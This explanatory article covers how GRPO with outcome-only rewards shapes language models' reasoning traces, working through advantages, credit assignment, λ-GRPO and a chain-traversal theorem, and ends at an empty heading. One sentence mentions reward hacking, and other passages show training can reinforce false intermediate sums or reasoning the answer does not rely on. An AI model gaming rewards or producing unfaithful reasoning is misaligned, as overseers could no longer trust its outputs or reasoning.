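# How rewarding only the final plan shapes a language model's intermediate reasoning under GRPO

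## Training on the final plan alone

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains language models by trial and error. The model writes several responses to the same question, a checker scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. Often the score depends only on the final answer, such as the result of a calculation or the route in a planning problem. The reasoning before the final answer is not scored, but it often still becomes longer and more orderly, with subgoals and checks. The score does not measure whether this reasoning is correct or whether the model relies on it to reach the answer.

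### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and one complete output for one prompt is a *rollout*. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that textbook reinforcement learning deals with an agent whose actions change its surroundings and which may receive reward at every step. A language model answering a question changes only its own text, so the algorithm can treat the whole rollout as a single action with a single reward.

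When a model reasons before it answers, the rollout has two parts. The *reasoning trace* is the text between the prompt and the final plan. The *final plan* is the part that is scored, such as a path, a sequence of actions or a number. For example, a prompt might ask for the shortest route from A to D on a map where roads join A to B (2 km), B to D (5 km), A to C (4 km) and C to D (1 km). In a good trace, the model calculates that the route through B is 7 km and the route through C is 5 km. It then gives A, C, D as the final plan.

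A *verifier* is a program that turns the final plan into a reward. For this map, it would check that every leg is a real road and that the total is 5 km, then return 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Verifiers for mathematics compare the final answer with a known one, and verifiers for code run tests, as Bay and Yearick (2026) describe in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

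The main alternative to learning from scores is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which people or other models supply example outputs and training raises the probability of each token in them. When the examples are worked solutions, the model learns to imitate the working as well as the answer, so the examples determine what its reasoning looks like. Reinforcement learning with a verifier needs only prompts, a way to check results and a model that sometimes succeeds, so nobody has to supply example outputs. Developers commonly run SFT first and then reinforcement learning.

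An *outcome reward* depends only on the final plan. A *process reward* scores individual steps. In the map example, the sum through B, the sum through C and the comparison would each get a separate score. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, define a process reward model as a function that divides a rollout into steps and assigns a reward to each. Under that definition, an outcome reward is the trivial case in which one step covers the whole rollout. Training a neural process reward model requires step-by-step human annotation, which is expensive. Sullivan and Koller add that such models are especially open to reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. According to *GraphPO* (2026), they also transfer poorly from one domain to another.

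Researchers use "sparse" to describe both rewards and annotation, but with different meanings. In *PDCR* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, a sparse reward is one that arrives only at the end of the rollout, with 1 or 0 for the final answer and nothing for the steps. Every training example can have such a reward. Annotation is sparse when only a few examples have step-level labels or worked traces and the rest have only a check on the final plan. For example, a thousand route problems with a verifier and no worked traces have a sparse reward and no annotation. If correct working is added to twenty of them, the annotation is sparse, while the reward on the other 980 stays the same. Annotation tends to stay sparse for practical reasons. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) notes that labels for which steps to take, and in which order, are costly,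 and that their quality can significantly affect the outcome of training.

### The GRPO update

One round of GRPO starts from a prompt, for which the current model samples a group of G rollouts. Bay and Yearick give 8 or 16 as the conventional group size, though *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, used 64. The verifier scores the final plan of each rollout. GRPO then converts each reward rᵢ into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse that rollout did than the others in its group:

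Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, that is, the square root of their average squared distance from μ. Suppose G is 4 and the model writes these rollouts for the map:

| Rollout | Reasoning trace | Final plan | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Through B: 2 + 5 = 7. Through C: 4 + 1 = 5. C is shorter. | A, C, D | 1 | +1 |
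| 2 | B is nearer to A than C is, so start with B. | A, B, D | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Go straight to D. | A, D | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Through B: 2 + 5 = 9. Through C: 4 + 1 = 6. C is shorter. | A, C, D | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so σ is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that divides by G − 1 when computing σ gives ±0.87, which changes only the scale.) A success is reinforced more strongly when fewer rollouts in the group succeed. If only rollout 1 had succeeded, the mean would have been 0.25 and σ about 0.43, giving rollout 1 an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

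A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by σ because it gives extra weight to prompts the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Lambert points out that dropping it also removes the extra weight from hard questions that only one rollout in many solves, and those may be exactly the questions worth learning from.

The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. In standard GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including those in the reasoning trace, so scoring only the plan also changes the reasoning. The drawback, according to *VeriGate* (2026), is that GRPO has no explicit mechanism for crediting one step differently from another.

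Two restraints keep the adjustment from becoming too large. One is *clipping*. The algorithm takes the ratio of the sampled text's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that produced it. Once that ratio has moved past a set limit in the desired direction, clipping stops the sample from pushing it further. Lambert explains that if the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, for example because a good rollout has become less likely, the correction still applies in full. The limit can be loose. In one training stage, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) set it so that clipping began only when the ratio reached eleven, having found that lower limits cut off the signal for many tokens and hurt performance.

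The other restraint is a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes the reference model, which stays fixed, from the model that sampled the group, which lags slightly behind the one in training. The penalty's weight varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* to 0.001, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration.

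### When every rollout scores the same

Suppose all four rollouts had ended in A, C, D. Each reward would be 1, so the mean would be 1 and every difference rᵢ − μ would be zero. If all four had failed, the rewards and their mean would be 0, and the differences would again be zero. In both cases the standard deviation is also zero, so the formula strictly gives 0/0, and the group's rewards contribute no gradient. Only the drift penalty, if there is one, still acts on the model. The model therefore gets no better at a hard problem from four wrong answers, even though the verifier correctly marks them all as wrong.

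Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a single GRPO step equals σ times the difference between two averages: the average direction that makes the correct rollouts more likely, minus the average direction that makes the incorrect ones more likely. If k of the G rollouts are correct, σ equals √(k(G − k))/G, so it is largest when half the rollouts are correct and zero when all or none are. The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out clipping and the drift penalty.

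Unanimous groups are common. If a model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a prompt it solves one time in twenty, 66% of groups of eight are unanimous. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They found that 44% of the problems would yield no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would yield none with groups of 64. The model had succeeded every time or never on 11.2% of the problems, and Bay and Yearick conclude that no group size would help with these. That is slightly too strong, since 64 failures do not prove a success rate of zero, but it is close enough for any practical group size. These figures describe one fixed model, and the share of unanimous groups changes during training as the model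 masters some prompts.

A common remedy is to discard unanimous groups. *Reasoning Curriculum*, following an earlier method called DAPO, trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't help with problems the model never solves. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) instead gives the model hints when all its unaided attempts have failed. The paper shows that, for the same number of samples, hints raise the chance of at least one success exactly when the model is more likely to succeed with the hint than without it. With both methods, an outcome reward can only strengthen what the model produces at least occasionally, with or without hints.

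### Where the practice came from

GRPO began as a way to save memory. DeepSeek was training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and the standard algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), required a second network of about the same size to predict the expected reward at each token. That network was also hard to train well because usually only the last token received a score. *DeepSeekMath* replaced its predictions with the average reward of the group. Training a supervised fine-tuned model this way on about 144,000 questions raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The rewards came from a learned reward model, not a rule-based verifier. The paper also described a version with process rewards.

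GRPO has been associated with elaborate reasoning since *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without SFT, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. It sampled 16 rollouts per question and used rule-based rewards. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include verification, reflection and attempts at alternative solutions. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

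DeepSeek's rules rewarded correct answers and, with equal weight, a format that put the reasoning between designated tags. The prompt also told the model to think before answering. People often summarise this as reasoning from answers alone, which is nearly right, because the rules did not grade the content of the reasoning. The traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with thousands of worked examples in a more readable style. Lambert's edition of November 2026 describes newer recipes, in which developers train several specialist models, each with SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one.

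### Present, valid, used

*Reasoning structure* means the kinds of steps in a trace, their order and how they depend on each other. Rollout 1 in the table has a simple structure of two sums followed by a comparison that needs both. Claims that outcome rewards "teach reasoning" conflate three questions about reasoning structure, and the map is enough to separate them.

The structure is present in rollouts 1 and 4 but not in rollout 3. A reader can see this, and a program can often detect it by counting or matching steps. The longer traces and frequent "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero are also evidence about whether structure is present. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* provides the same kind of evidence by scoring how closely a model's reasoning process aligns with that of a more capable teacher.

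Rollout 4 has the same layout as rollout 1, but its reasoning is invalid because it gives 2 + 5 as 9 and 4 + 1 as 6. These errors don't change the result of the comparison, so the plan is still correct, the verifier returns 1, and GRPO gives the false sums the same advantage of +1 as the true ones. Catching the errors requires checking each step against the rules of the task, regardless of the final plan.

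The model might have picked A, C, D directly from the map and written the sums as an accompaniment, and reading the trace more carefully can't rule this out. An experimenter can test whether the model uses the trace by changing rollout 1 so that the route through C comes to 14 km and the route through B is shorter, then letting the model write the final plan. If the model switches to A, B, D, the plan depended on the trace. If it still writes A, C, D, either it never relied on the sums or it noticed the error and corrected it without saying so, and telling those apart takes more work.

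These questions are independent. A model can write valid sums and choose a plan without using them. It can also choose C because of the 9 and 6 it wrote, even though the trace is false.

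## How one final score reaches every intermediate token

In the map example, rollout 1's advantage of +1 applied equally to the comparison that settled the answer and to the full stops around it. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding how much to reinforce each token or step based on the final result. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) argue that GRPO fails at credit assignment. They point out that if a rollout succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, GRPO reinforces the preamble and filler as much as that step.

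That is accurate for a single rollout, but training adds up contributions from many rollouts, and the same filler also appears in rollouts that fail. These contributions partly cancel, so whether a kind of step becomes more common depends on their sum.

### The average push on one token

Training aims to raise the model's average reward. Let R be the final reward, h the text so far (the prompt and every token already written) and a the next token, which the model writes with probability π(a | h). The direction that raises the average reward fastest is

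∇E[R] = E[ Σ R ∇ log π(a | h) ]

Here E is an average over the model's own rollouts, the sum runs over the tokens of a rollout, and ∇ log π(a | h) is the change in the parameters that makes token a more likely after h. As in GRPO, the same final reward multiplies every token's term in the sum. *Reconciling Conflicting Signals in LLM Post-Training* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a separate value for each token without changing the average.

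At any position in the text, the term ∇ log π(a | h) depends only on the text so far, h, and the token chosen there, a. We can therefore replace R with its average over all the ways the rollout might continue, E[R | h, a]. For right-or-wrong rewards, this average is the model's chance of success once it has written a.

We can also subtract E[R | h], the chance of success before the model chose the token. This costs nothing, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Making one token more likely makes the others less likely, so a number that is the same for all of them has no effect on average. The result is

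∇E[R] = E[ Σ A(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h) ], where A(h, a) = E[R | h, a] − E[R | h]

The *token advantage*, A(h, a), is how much the token changes the chance of success, given the text so far and assuming the current model writes the rest. If the model succeeds 60% of the time from some point, and 75% of the time after a particular next token, that token's advantage is +0.15.

A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Each time the model reaches the text h, the average push on the logit of token a is π(a | h) × A(h, a). If a token makes no difference to success, A(h, a) is zero, so the token gets no push on average, even if the rollouts containing it score well.

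GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward instead of E[R | h] and divides by σ. For right-or-wrong rewards, neither change alters the average direction of the update for a given prompt. Singh, Chen and colleagues prove in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) that the expected GRPO update is the gradient of the prompt's success probability times a positive number. Their proof assumes fresh rollouts and no clipping.

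The disagreement with Mishra and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. They use the prompt's average success as the baseline at every position, so every token in a rollout gets the same number. But the choice of baseline doesn't affect the average update, so different tokens can still be pushed very differently on average, even though their numbers are equal within each rollout.

### Accompanying success and causing it

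Suppose the model works out both routes correctly in half of its rollouts on the map problem and guesses in the other half. Just before giving its plan, it sometimes writes "So the answer is clear", which has no effect on the plan.

| Text so far | Share of rollouts | Chance of writing the phrase | Success with the phrase | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 50% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
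| A guess | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The phrase's token advantage is zero because, in each row of the table, the success rate is the same with and without it. The phrase still correlates with success across all rollouts, which succeed 74% of the time when they contain it and 26% when they don't.

A group of 100 rollouts with correct working illustrates the cancellation. Their average reward is 0.9, which is 0.4 above the overall mean of 0.5. In 80 of them the model wrote the phrase, and each of these raises the phrase's logit in proportion to 0.4 × (1 − 0.8), for a total of 6.4. In the other 20 the model wrote something else. Reinforcing that alternative lowers the phrase's logit in proportion to 0.4 × 0.8 each time, which also totals 6.4, so the net change is zero.

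The phrase can still become more common because it tends to follow correct working. If training raises the share of rollouts with correct working from 50% to 90%, the phrase will appear in 74% of rollouts instead of 50%. Someone who counted phrases before and after training would see the increase but could not tell whether training had reinforced the phrase itself.

The formula also has no term for whether a statement is true. Suppose the model has written "Through B: 2 + 5 =" and continues with 7 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%. On this map, the false total makes the route through B look even worse, so the model chooses C more reliably. If it succeeds 95% of the time after 9 and 85% after 7, its average success rate is 86%. The token advantage is then +0.09 for 9 and −0.01 for 7, so the average update moves probability from the correct total to the false one.

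On a map where the route through B is shorter, the same mistake would lower the chance of success, so the update would make the mistake less likely. Training on varied prompts can therefore discourage errors that a single prompt would reinforce, which is one reason to expect GRPO to favour correct reasoning on average.

The token advantage also depends on how well the current model can continue from that token. A model might succeed half the time by guessing, but only 30% of the time when it starts by listing every route, because it tends to lose track. Training will then make the list less likely, even if a better model would succeed 95% of the time after writing the same list. Outcome rewards start to favour a sound opening only when the model can follow it through often enough to beat its alternatives.

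### Where real updates depart from the average

These results describe an average over unlimited samples, but each training step uses only a few groups. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats a rollout's advantage as a sum of unobserved contributions from its tokens. The update to each token then includes the contributions of all the other tokens as well as its own. In a long trace, the other tokens' contributions can vary far more than the token's own, and they act as noise in its update.

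Suppose each rollout is scored right or wrong and about half succeed. Detecting a 40-percentage-point difference in success rate between two choices at the same point in the text, at twice its standard error, takes about 13 rollouts with each choice, while detecting a two-point difference takes about 5,000. A decisive step can therefore stand out from the noise quickly, but updates to a slightly useful step or a harmless phrase are mostly chance for a long time. A group of eight can easily reinforce filler that happened to appear in its successful rollouts.

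A single group also limits how GRPO can change the model. Each rollout contributes the direction that makes the whole rollout more likely, and GRPO adds these directions together with weights that sum to zero. With eight rollouts, the update must lie in a space of at most seven dimensions, even if the rollouts contain thousands of tokens. Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K and measured the effective number of directions among the rollouts' contributions. It stayed near two for groups of two, four and eight, although the model still learned faster with larger groups. They infer that GRPO is poorly suited to learning which step in a chain matters. Singh and colleagues note that the average over many groups doesn't have to lie in the space that any one group spans. The restriction therefore slows learning about individual steps but doesn't rule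 it out.

The formula for the push on a logit treats every piece of text as separately adjustable, but in a real model the same parameters produce all the text. If what the model learns about comparing totals on one map carries over to others, no single map has to supply 5,000 rollouts. However, an update that encourages a useful comparison can also encourage phrases that the model produces by similar means, even where those phrases have no effect.

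Adam, a common optimiser, can add a side effect because it rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses variants of GRPO that weight successes and failures differently, so a group's advantages no longer sum to zero. Under Adam, this imbalance moves all rarely sampled tokens up or down together by the same step, regardless of how they affected success. Standard GRPO avoids this imbalance because its advantages sum to zero within each group.

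Normalisation moderately increases the weight of very easy and very hard prompts. For groups of eight, Singh and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier of about 1.9 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 2.5 for one it solves one time in twenty. With graded rewards, such as partial credit for a nearly correct route, normalisation can also shift the direction of the update a little. According to *ResT* (2025), dividing by the true standard deviation leaves the average direction unbiased, but using the group's own estimates introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size.

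Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the old and new probabilities are still equal. If the algorithm reuses the batch for further updates, clipping can stop it from reinforcing some tokens before others. With a limit of 20%, a token from a successful rollout that starts with a probability of 1% is no longer reinforced once it reaches 1.2%, while one that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Rare steps therefore become common more slowly. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that DAPO uses different upper and lower limits. Clipping makes tokens contribute unequally to the update, but *Self-Credit* (2026) stresses that these differences do not reflect how much each action contributed to the outcome.

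The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each rollout before it combines the rollouts, so a token in a 400-token rollout has a quarter of the weight of a token in a 100-token rollout with the same advantage. Suppose the harmless phrase lengthens a rollout from 100 tokens to 125. After correct working, the upward total of 6.4 is divided by 125 and the downward total of 6.4 by 100, so the net push is downwards. After a guess, the average advantage is negative, so the signs reverse and the net push is upwards. Dividing by length therefore discourages padding where the model is doing well and encourages it where the model is failing. DAPO largely removes this effect by giving every token in the group equal weight.

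### The tree of shared openings

Rollouts for the same prompt often start with the same words. Rollouts 1 and 4 on the map both begin "Through B: 2 + 5 =", then one continues with 7 and the other with 9. Sullivan and Koller showed in a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 that these shared openings give GRPO a hidden form of step-by-step reward.

They arrange each group as a tree. The root contains all the rollouts, and each branch contains rollouts whose tokens are identical so far. A branch splits where its rollouts diverge, until each rollout has its own branch. The text between one split and the next counts as a step, and its reward is the mean final reward of all the rollouts that contain it. This mean is a *Monte Carlo* estimate (an average over random samples) of how often the model succeeds after writing that text. If a step's reward is r̄, its advantage is (r̄ − μ)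 / σ, where μ and σ are still the mean and standard deviation of the whole group's rewards.

Sullivan and Koller prove that an objective built from these step advantages equals the GRPO objective built from final rewards. At each token in a step shared by m rollouts, the rollouts have the same preceding text and the same next token, so their contributions to the update differ only in the advantage. The step advantage is the average of the m rollout advantages, so adding it m times gives the same total as adding the rollout advantages themselves. The same argument applies to every step in the tree, and together these steps cover every token in the group.

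One of the proof's two assumptions is that every token in the group has equal weight, as in DAPO. Under the original length rule, the copies of a shared token carry different weights when their rollouts have different lengths, so a plain average no longer reproduces the total. Sullivan and Koller defend the assumption by saying that common training software already uses equal weights.

The other is that the algorithm updates the model only once per batch, so clipping has no effect. With more updates, clipping could stop a successful rollout from raising a shared token's probability while still letting a failed rollout lower it. The token's copies would then no longer contribute in proportion to their advantages, and the equality would fail.

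Their worked example has six rollouts with final rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. Rollouts 3, 4 and 5 share an opening, and in their diagram of the tree rollouts 4 and 5 stay together for two more tokens. The group's mean is 0.417. Its standard deviation is 0.376 if the software divides by G − 1, which gives these step advantages:

| Step | Mean reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening shared by rollouts 3, 4 and 5 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
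| Rest of rollout 3 | 1 | +1.55 |
| Rest of rollouts 4 and 5, shared or not | 0 | −1.11 |
| Rollouts 1, 2 and 6 | 0.5 | +0.22 |

(Dividing by G instead gives the opening an advantage of −0.24.) Rollout 3 is the best in the group, yet the update makes its opening less likely, because the same opening also led to two failures. The opening's advantage counts three times, once for each rollout that contains it, for a total of −0.66. The three rollouts' own advantages, +1.55 − 1.11 − 1.11, add up to the same total apart from rounding.

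Sullivan and Koller regard this as a defect, since the model becomes less likely to begin its best rollout again. But the number is a reasonable estimate of the average push. From this opening the model averaged 0.33, below the group's 0.417, so the opening was a slight disadvantage for the model before the update. The same update also makes the good continuation more likely after the opening and the bad ones less likely. If that change comes quickly enough, the opening's mean reward will rise above the group's and its advantage will turn positive, but the model may stop producing the opening before then.

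A small controlled experiment suggests that this can happen. Sullivan and Koller rewarded a model for producing one target path in six settings with different penalties, using five random seeds per setting and groups of 16. Models trained with GRPO produced the target early on but often failed to settle on it. A modified method that reduces the weight of shared steps reached the target more often in all six settings.

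### How much the rollouts overlap

If no rollouts shared any text, the tree would be flat, with every rollout attached directly to the root, and the step rewards would reduce to ordinary outcome rewards. To see how often this happens, Sullivan and Koller trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on OpenRS, a set of mathematics problems. One run used groups of six rollouts for 1,675 steps, and another used groups of 36 for 275 steps. Only 12 of the 6,700 trees in the first run were flat. Overlap between rollouts also increased during training.

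A tree stops being flat as soon as two rollouts agree for one token longer than the whole group does. This can happen easily, because models that have learned a house style often begin with the same few words. Sullivan and Koller separately tracked how much of each rollout lies in a shared opening, which is more informative than the count of flat trees.

As a model grows more certain of its wording during training, its rollouts will share longer openings. If two rollouts have a 95% chance of agreeing on each next token, the chance that they are still identical after 100 tokens is 0.6%. At 99% agreement, that chance is 37%, but it falls to about 0.004% after 1,000 tokens. Sampling at a temperature of 0.75, as in these runs, makes likely tokens even more likely, which increases overlap. In a trace of thousands of tokens, the shared part can cover how the model approaches the problem but seldom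 reaches the details of the working.

### λ-GRPO

The modified method in the controlled experiment is λ-GRPO, in which Sullivan and Koller divide each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it, so a shared step counts once however many rollouts contain it. In the six-rollout example, this weakens the total push on the opening from −0.66 to −0.22, which is still negative. They acknowledge that the method only lessens this problem. It does fully remove a related effect, in which a successful opening gains extra weight only because many rollouts used it, making the model less likely to try anything else.

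They compared the two methods on the same Qwen model and on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with and without the drift penalty, using groups of six for 1,000 steps. On average, λ-GRPO raised the best accuracy on held-out OpenRS problems by more than 10% over GRPO, and reached it in less than half as many steps. The extra computing cost was negligible, because the method only has to detect openings that the rollouts already share. Average accuracy on five other mathematics benchmarks was as follows:

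| Model | Drift penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | none | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.04 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama, 1B | none | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama, 1B | 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of the 20 individual comparisons. Several of them are too noisy to mean much, since the reported uncertainty for the trained Qwen models on the AIME 2024 competition is about nine points. The clearest gain is on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, where Qwen without the penalty scored 76.6% after GRPO and 84.6% after λ-GRPO. The same model had scored 83.0% before any training, so most of that gap comes from avoiding damage that GRPO did. With the penalty, GRPO was ahead on MATH-500 by 86.6% to 83.4%. Sullivan and Koller recognise that models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and a single training dataset are a narrow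 basis, and the results do not show whether the gains hold for larger models.

λ-GRPO also changes what training optimises on average. As *ARCA* (2026) observes of token weights in general, they leave the reward unchanged but redistribute it among the tokens. Here the redistribution upsets the cancellation that protected the harmless phrase. Suppose ten rollouts share an identical correct solution, with rewards averaging 0.4 above the group's mean, and eight of them then add the phrase, which the model writes 80% of the time. Under GRPO, the upward push is 8 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.64 and the downward push is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. Under λ-GRPO each branch counts once, so 0.08 upwards meets 0.32 downwards, and the phrase becomes less likely even though it did no harm. In successful contexts this evens out the choice between continuations, which may help the model explore and could explain part of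 the faster learning. It also means that the improvement in the benchmarks is not evidence of more accurate credit for each step.

### What the theorem adds

The equality between GRPO and step rewards holds for every group of rollouts because it only regroups the same sum. Each step reward is an average of final rewards that GRPO already uses, so the theorem adds no new information. By contrast, methods that stop at an intermediate step and sample extra continuations obtain new outcomes for that step.

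The regrouping does show where a group has evidence about a particular choice. In the six-rollout example, rollouts 3, 4 and 5 reached the same point and then split. One rollout took one continuation and earned 1, while the other two took the other continuation and earned 0. Subtracting the average reward from that point, 0.33, gives +0.67 for the first continuation and −0.33 for the second. These are direct estimates of the token advantages at the split, although the first is based on one rollout and the second on two. Comparisons like this, repeated over many groups, contribute to the average push that results from giving every token in a rollout the same score.

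After a rollout's last split from the others, every remaining token gets that rollout's own advantage, as Mishra and colleagues describe. The comparison also requires the text to be identical from the beginning. Rollouts 1 and 4 both write "Through C: 4 + 1 =", but they have already diverged at 7 and 9, so the tree treats these words as separate steps. Two traces with the same sums but different first words would share no steps.

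Sullivan and Koller suggest that their findings call into question the need to adapt GRPO to step-level rewards. The theorem alone cannot support that conclusion, because most of a long trace may come after the last split, and a step reward computed from final rewards measures whether the final plan succeeds, not whether the step is correct. In the map example, the tree splits where rollout 4 makes its first mistake. Both continuations end in the right plan, so the hidden step reward is 1 for both the correct "2 + 5 = 7" and the incorrect "2 + 5 = 9".

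## When final rewards produce a step-by-step procedure

On the map, a trace with false sums could earn the same reward as a correct one. In other tasks, a wrong step often ruins the answer, so training on the answer alone can produce a correct procedure. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* for a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on a task that involves following a chain of links. They train it by *policy gradient*, the family of methods that includes GRPO. The model learns to follow the chain if enough of the training problems are short, but it learns almost nothing if all of them are long.

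### The chain identification task

Each problem has two separate chains of n vertices (points) and a starting vertex. For example, the chains might be 3 → 7 → 1 → 5 and 8 → 2 → 6 → 4. The prompt lists the six links in any order, such as 2 → 6, 3 → 7, 1 → 5, 8 → 2, 7 → 1, 6 → 4, and then gives the starting vertex, say 7. The model writes one vertex after another until it writes 5 or 4, the ends of the two chains. The reward is 1 if it stops at 5, the end of the chain that contains 7, and 0 if it stops at 4. A random guess earns 0.5 on average.

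The shortest trace that follows the links is "1, 5". The trace "3, 7, 1, 5" earns the same reward, although it starts by going the wrong way. So does "2, 6, 7, 1, 5", which crosses to the other chain and back. Ran-Milo and colleagues call a step forward if it follows a link, backward if it goes against one, and a switch if it crosses between chains. A *chain traversal* is a trace with only forward steps.

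Ran-Milo and colleagues first prove that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every such problem by naming the end of the chain immediately. A fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of rounds of computation, while the chains can be any length. The proof assumes that the model stores its numbers with limited precision and that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using gates that count their inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input size, but limits how many inputs each gate can have. They show that a model that always solved chain identification in one step could also solve one of the hardest problems in NC¹, which would contradict the conjecture. The result still holds if the model may write any fixed number of intermediate steps.

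This theorem rules out only perfect performance. The proof guarantees a shortfall of 1/((2n)! × 2(n − 1)), which is less than one in 10¹⁹ for chains of ten vertices, so a model that answered in one step might still do well on typical problems.

With intermediate steps, a single layer is enough, and more than one procedure works. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct one set of parameters that almost always produces a chain traversal, and another that usually steps backward, occasionally steps forward and almost never switches chains. The second model can be made to move back and forth along the correct chain for arbitrarily many steps before it reaches the end. Both can earn a reward arbitrarily close to 1, so the reward alone does not determine which procedure training will find.

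### Three numbers that control every step

The training theorems concern a transformer with one simplified ("linear") layer of attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model scores each link in the prompt α if it leaves the current vertex, β if it arrives there and γ otherwise. A vertex's logit is the sum of the scores of all links that start or end at it. In the middle of a chain, the next vertex has a logit of α + γ, the previous one has β + γ, and most others have 2γ. A forward step is therefore e^(α − β) times as likely as a backward one.

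The same three numbers apply at every vertex of every chain, because the starting parameters treat all vertices alike and training preserves that symmetry. So if training on short problems raises α relative to β and γ, forward steps also become more likely on long problems.

The theorems also make these assumptions:

- The model can write only vertices and cannot write the same vertex twice in a row.
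- Before training, a forward step is somewhat more likely than a backward one, and the chance of a switch is not negligible.
- Training changes only the attention scores, in very small steps that follow the exact average gradient.

### Simplicity mass and the two training theorems

The difficulty of a problem depends on how far the starting vertex is from the end of its chain. If Q(i) is the probability that a training problem starts at the i-th vertex, the *s-simplicity mass* of the training data is

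Q(n − s) + Q(n − s + 1) + … + Q(n − 1),

which is the share of problems that start at most s steps from the end. For example, suppose the chains have 100 vertices, 20% of the problems start three steps from the end and the other 80% start 60 steps away. The 3-simplicity mass is 0.2. The 50-simplicity mass is also 0.2, because no problem starts between four and 50 steps away.

The positive theorem requires this kind of gap. For a fixed distance s and a fixed fraction a of the chain, the s-simplicity mass and the ⌈an⌉-simplicity mass must both equal the same c > 0, where ⌈an⌉ is a times n, rounded up. Then, after a training time of order n²/(cε²), the model takes a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε at every point, wherever the test problem starts. With uniformly distributed starts on chains of 100, the two masses in the example would be 3% and 51%, so the theorem would not apply.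 Ran-Milo and colleagues think the gap requirement is an artefact of their proof, since training also succeeds without the gap in their experiments.

The guarantee applies to each step separately, so the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the trace. If each step is forward with probability 99%, a 50-step problem has a 61% chance of a trace with no wrong steps. To keep the error of a whole traversal fixed, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/n. This raises the bound on training time to order n⁴/c, which is still polynomial in the length of the chain.

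The negative theorem covers training data whose ⌈an⌉-simplicity mass is zero, so every problem is long. The model's traces remain almost the same as before training until a time of order e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant. The analysis uses the exact gradient, which is exponentially small, so the delay is not caused by too few samples. Neither theorem covers training data in which the length of the shortest problems grows with n, but more slowly than linearly.

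### Why short problems help with long ones

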